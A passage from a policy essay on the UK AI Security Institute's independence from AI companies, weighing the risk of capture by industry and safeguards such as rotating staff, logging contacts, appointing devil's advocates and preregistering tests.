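These examples don't settle the matter, because outsiders can't count the findings that AISI has withheld. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The New York Times reporter watched the red team extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, and the newspaper agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot. That was very likely the right decision, but it also spared a company some bad publicity. Outsiders can't tell whether a finding is withheld for good reason or as a favour to a company.

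Critics have mostly objected to AISI's position rather than accused its staff of bias. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 that testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies prioritise tests of performance and reputational risks, and outside testers with limited access tend to adopt the same priorities. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical ability but found that it still relied on voluntary cooperation and was cut off from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a separate regulator with the power to compel access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

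Defenders point to AISI's openness. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's praise and claims that AISI publishes its methods and findings through Inspect. This is only partly right, since AISI keeps some tests confidential. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue more convincingly that AISI can act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. An office in San Francisco might have weakened that reputation slightly in other countries, even if its staff behaved perfectly.

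AISI's agenda has narrowed, but the clearest example came from ministers. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among those who objected. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the turn towards defence, which came as large AI companies were also moving into national security work.

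Developers may have been pleased to see AISI drop the subject of bias, which had caused them a lot of embarrassment. There is no evidence that they asked for the change, and the government had its own reasons, including wanting good relations with the Trump administration. A researcher who saw only that the agenda had shrunk could easily have blamed capture by industry. Researchers would have the same difficulty identifying the cause if a San Francisco team gradually changed its research priorities.

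### Rotation and other safeguards

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the best-known method for keeping inspectors independent of the people they work beside. It keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and normally moves them after at most seven years. This limits how close they can get to the plant's managers, but it also removes inspectors who know the plant well. Inspectors from the Commission's regional offices also visit, so the residents are not the only people judging the plant.

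AISI would have found rotation difficult. It could have brought British staff home after two or three years, but the office was also supposed to hire people who would not leave the Bay Area. Rotating those people between the companies they examined would have changed little, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic know each other and often change jobs. Cultural capture would therefore have been hardest to prevent among the recruits AISI most needed a Californian office to reach.

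Another safeguard is to separate the people who deal with a company from those who judge it. San Francisco staff could have handled access and technical questions while London staff wrote the conclusions. But judging by the Defense Innovation Unit's first year, developers might soon have stopped bothering with an AISI office that couldn't make decisions.

AISI could also have kept a public record of its contacts with companies, though formal records miss a great deal. In *Watching the Watchdogs*, Gerken, Irlbeck and colleagues used smartphone location data to trace visits between the SEC and companies' headquarters, and found that many took place outside formal investigations. A log of AISI's official meetings would have missed dinners and parties, where Kwak would expect much of the influence to happen.

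Carpenter and Moss's book also recommends independent outside experts and official devil's advocates, whose job is to argue against an agency's preferred view. AISI could assign someone in London to argue that each model is more dangerous than the testers think. This would cost perhaps one salary and be useful whether or not AISI had staff in California.

Preregistration, which AISI already practises, may be the easiest protection to apply. Fixing the scoring method in advance gives a tester who has grown fond of a company less room to reinterpret a bad result. It doesn't stop anyone from choosing an easy test or leaving the finished report unpublished. AISI could reduce the second risk by agreeing with each developer, before testing starts, on a date after which it may publish its main findings.
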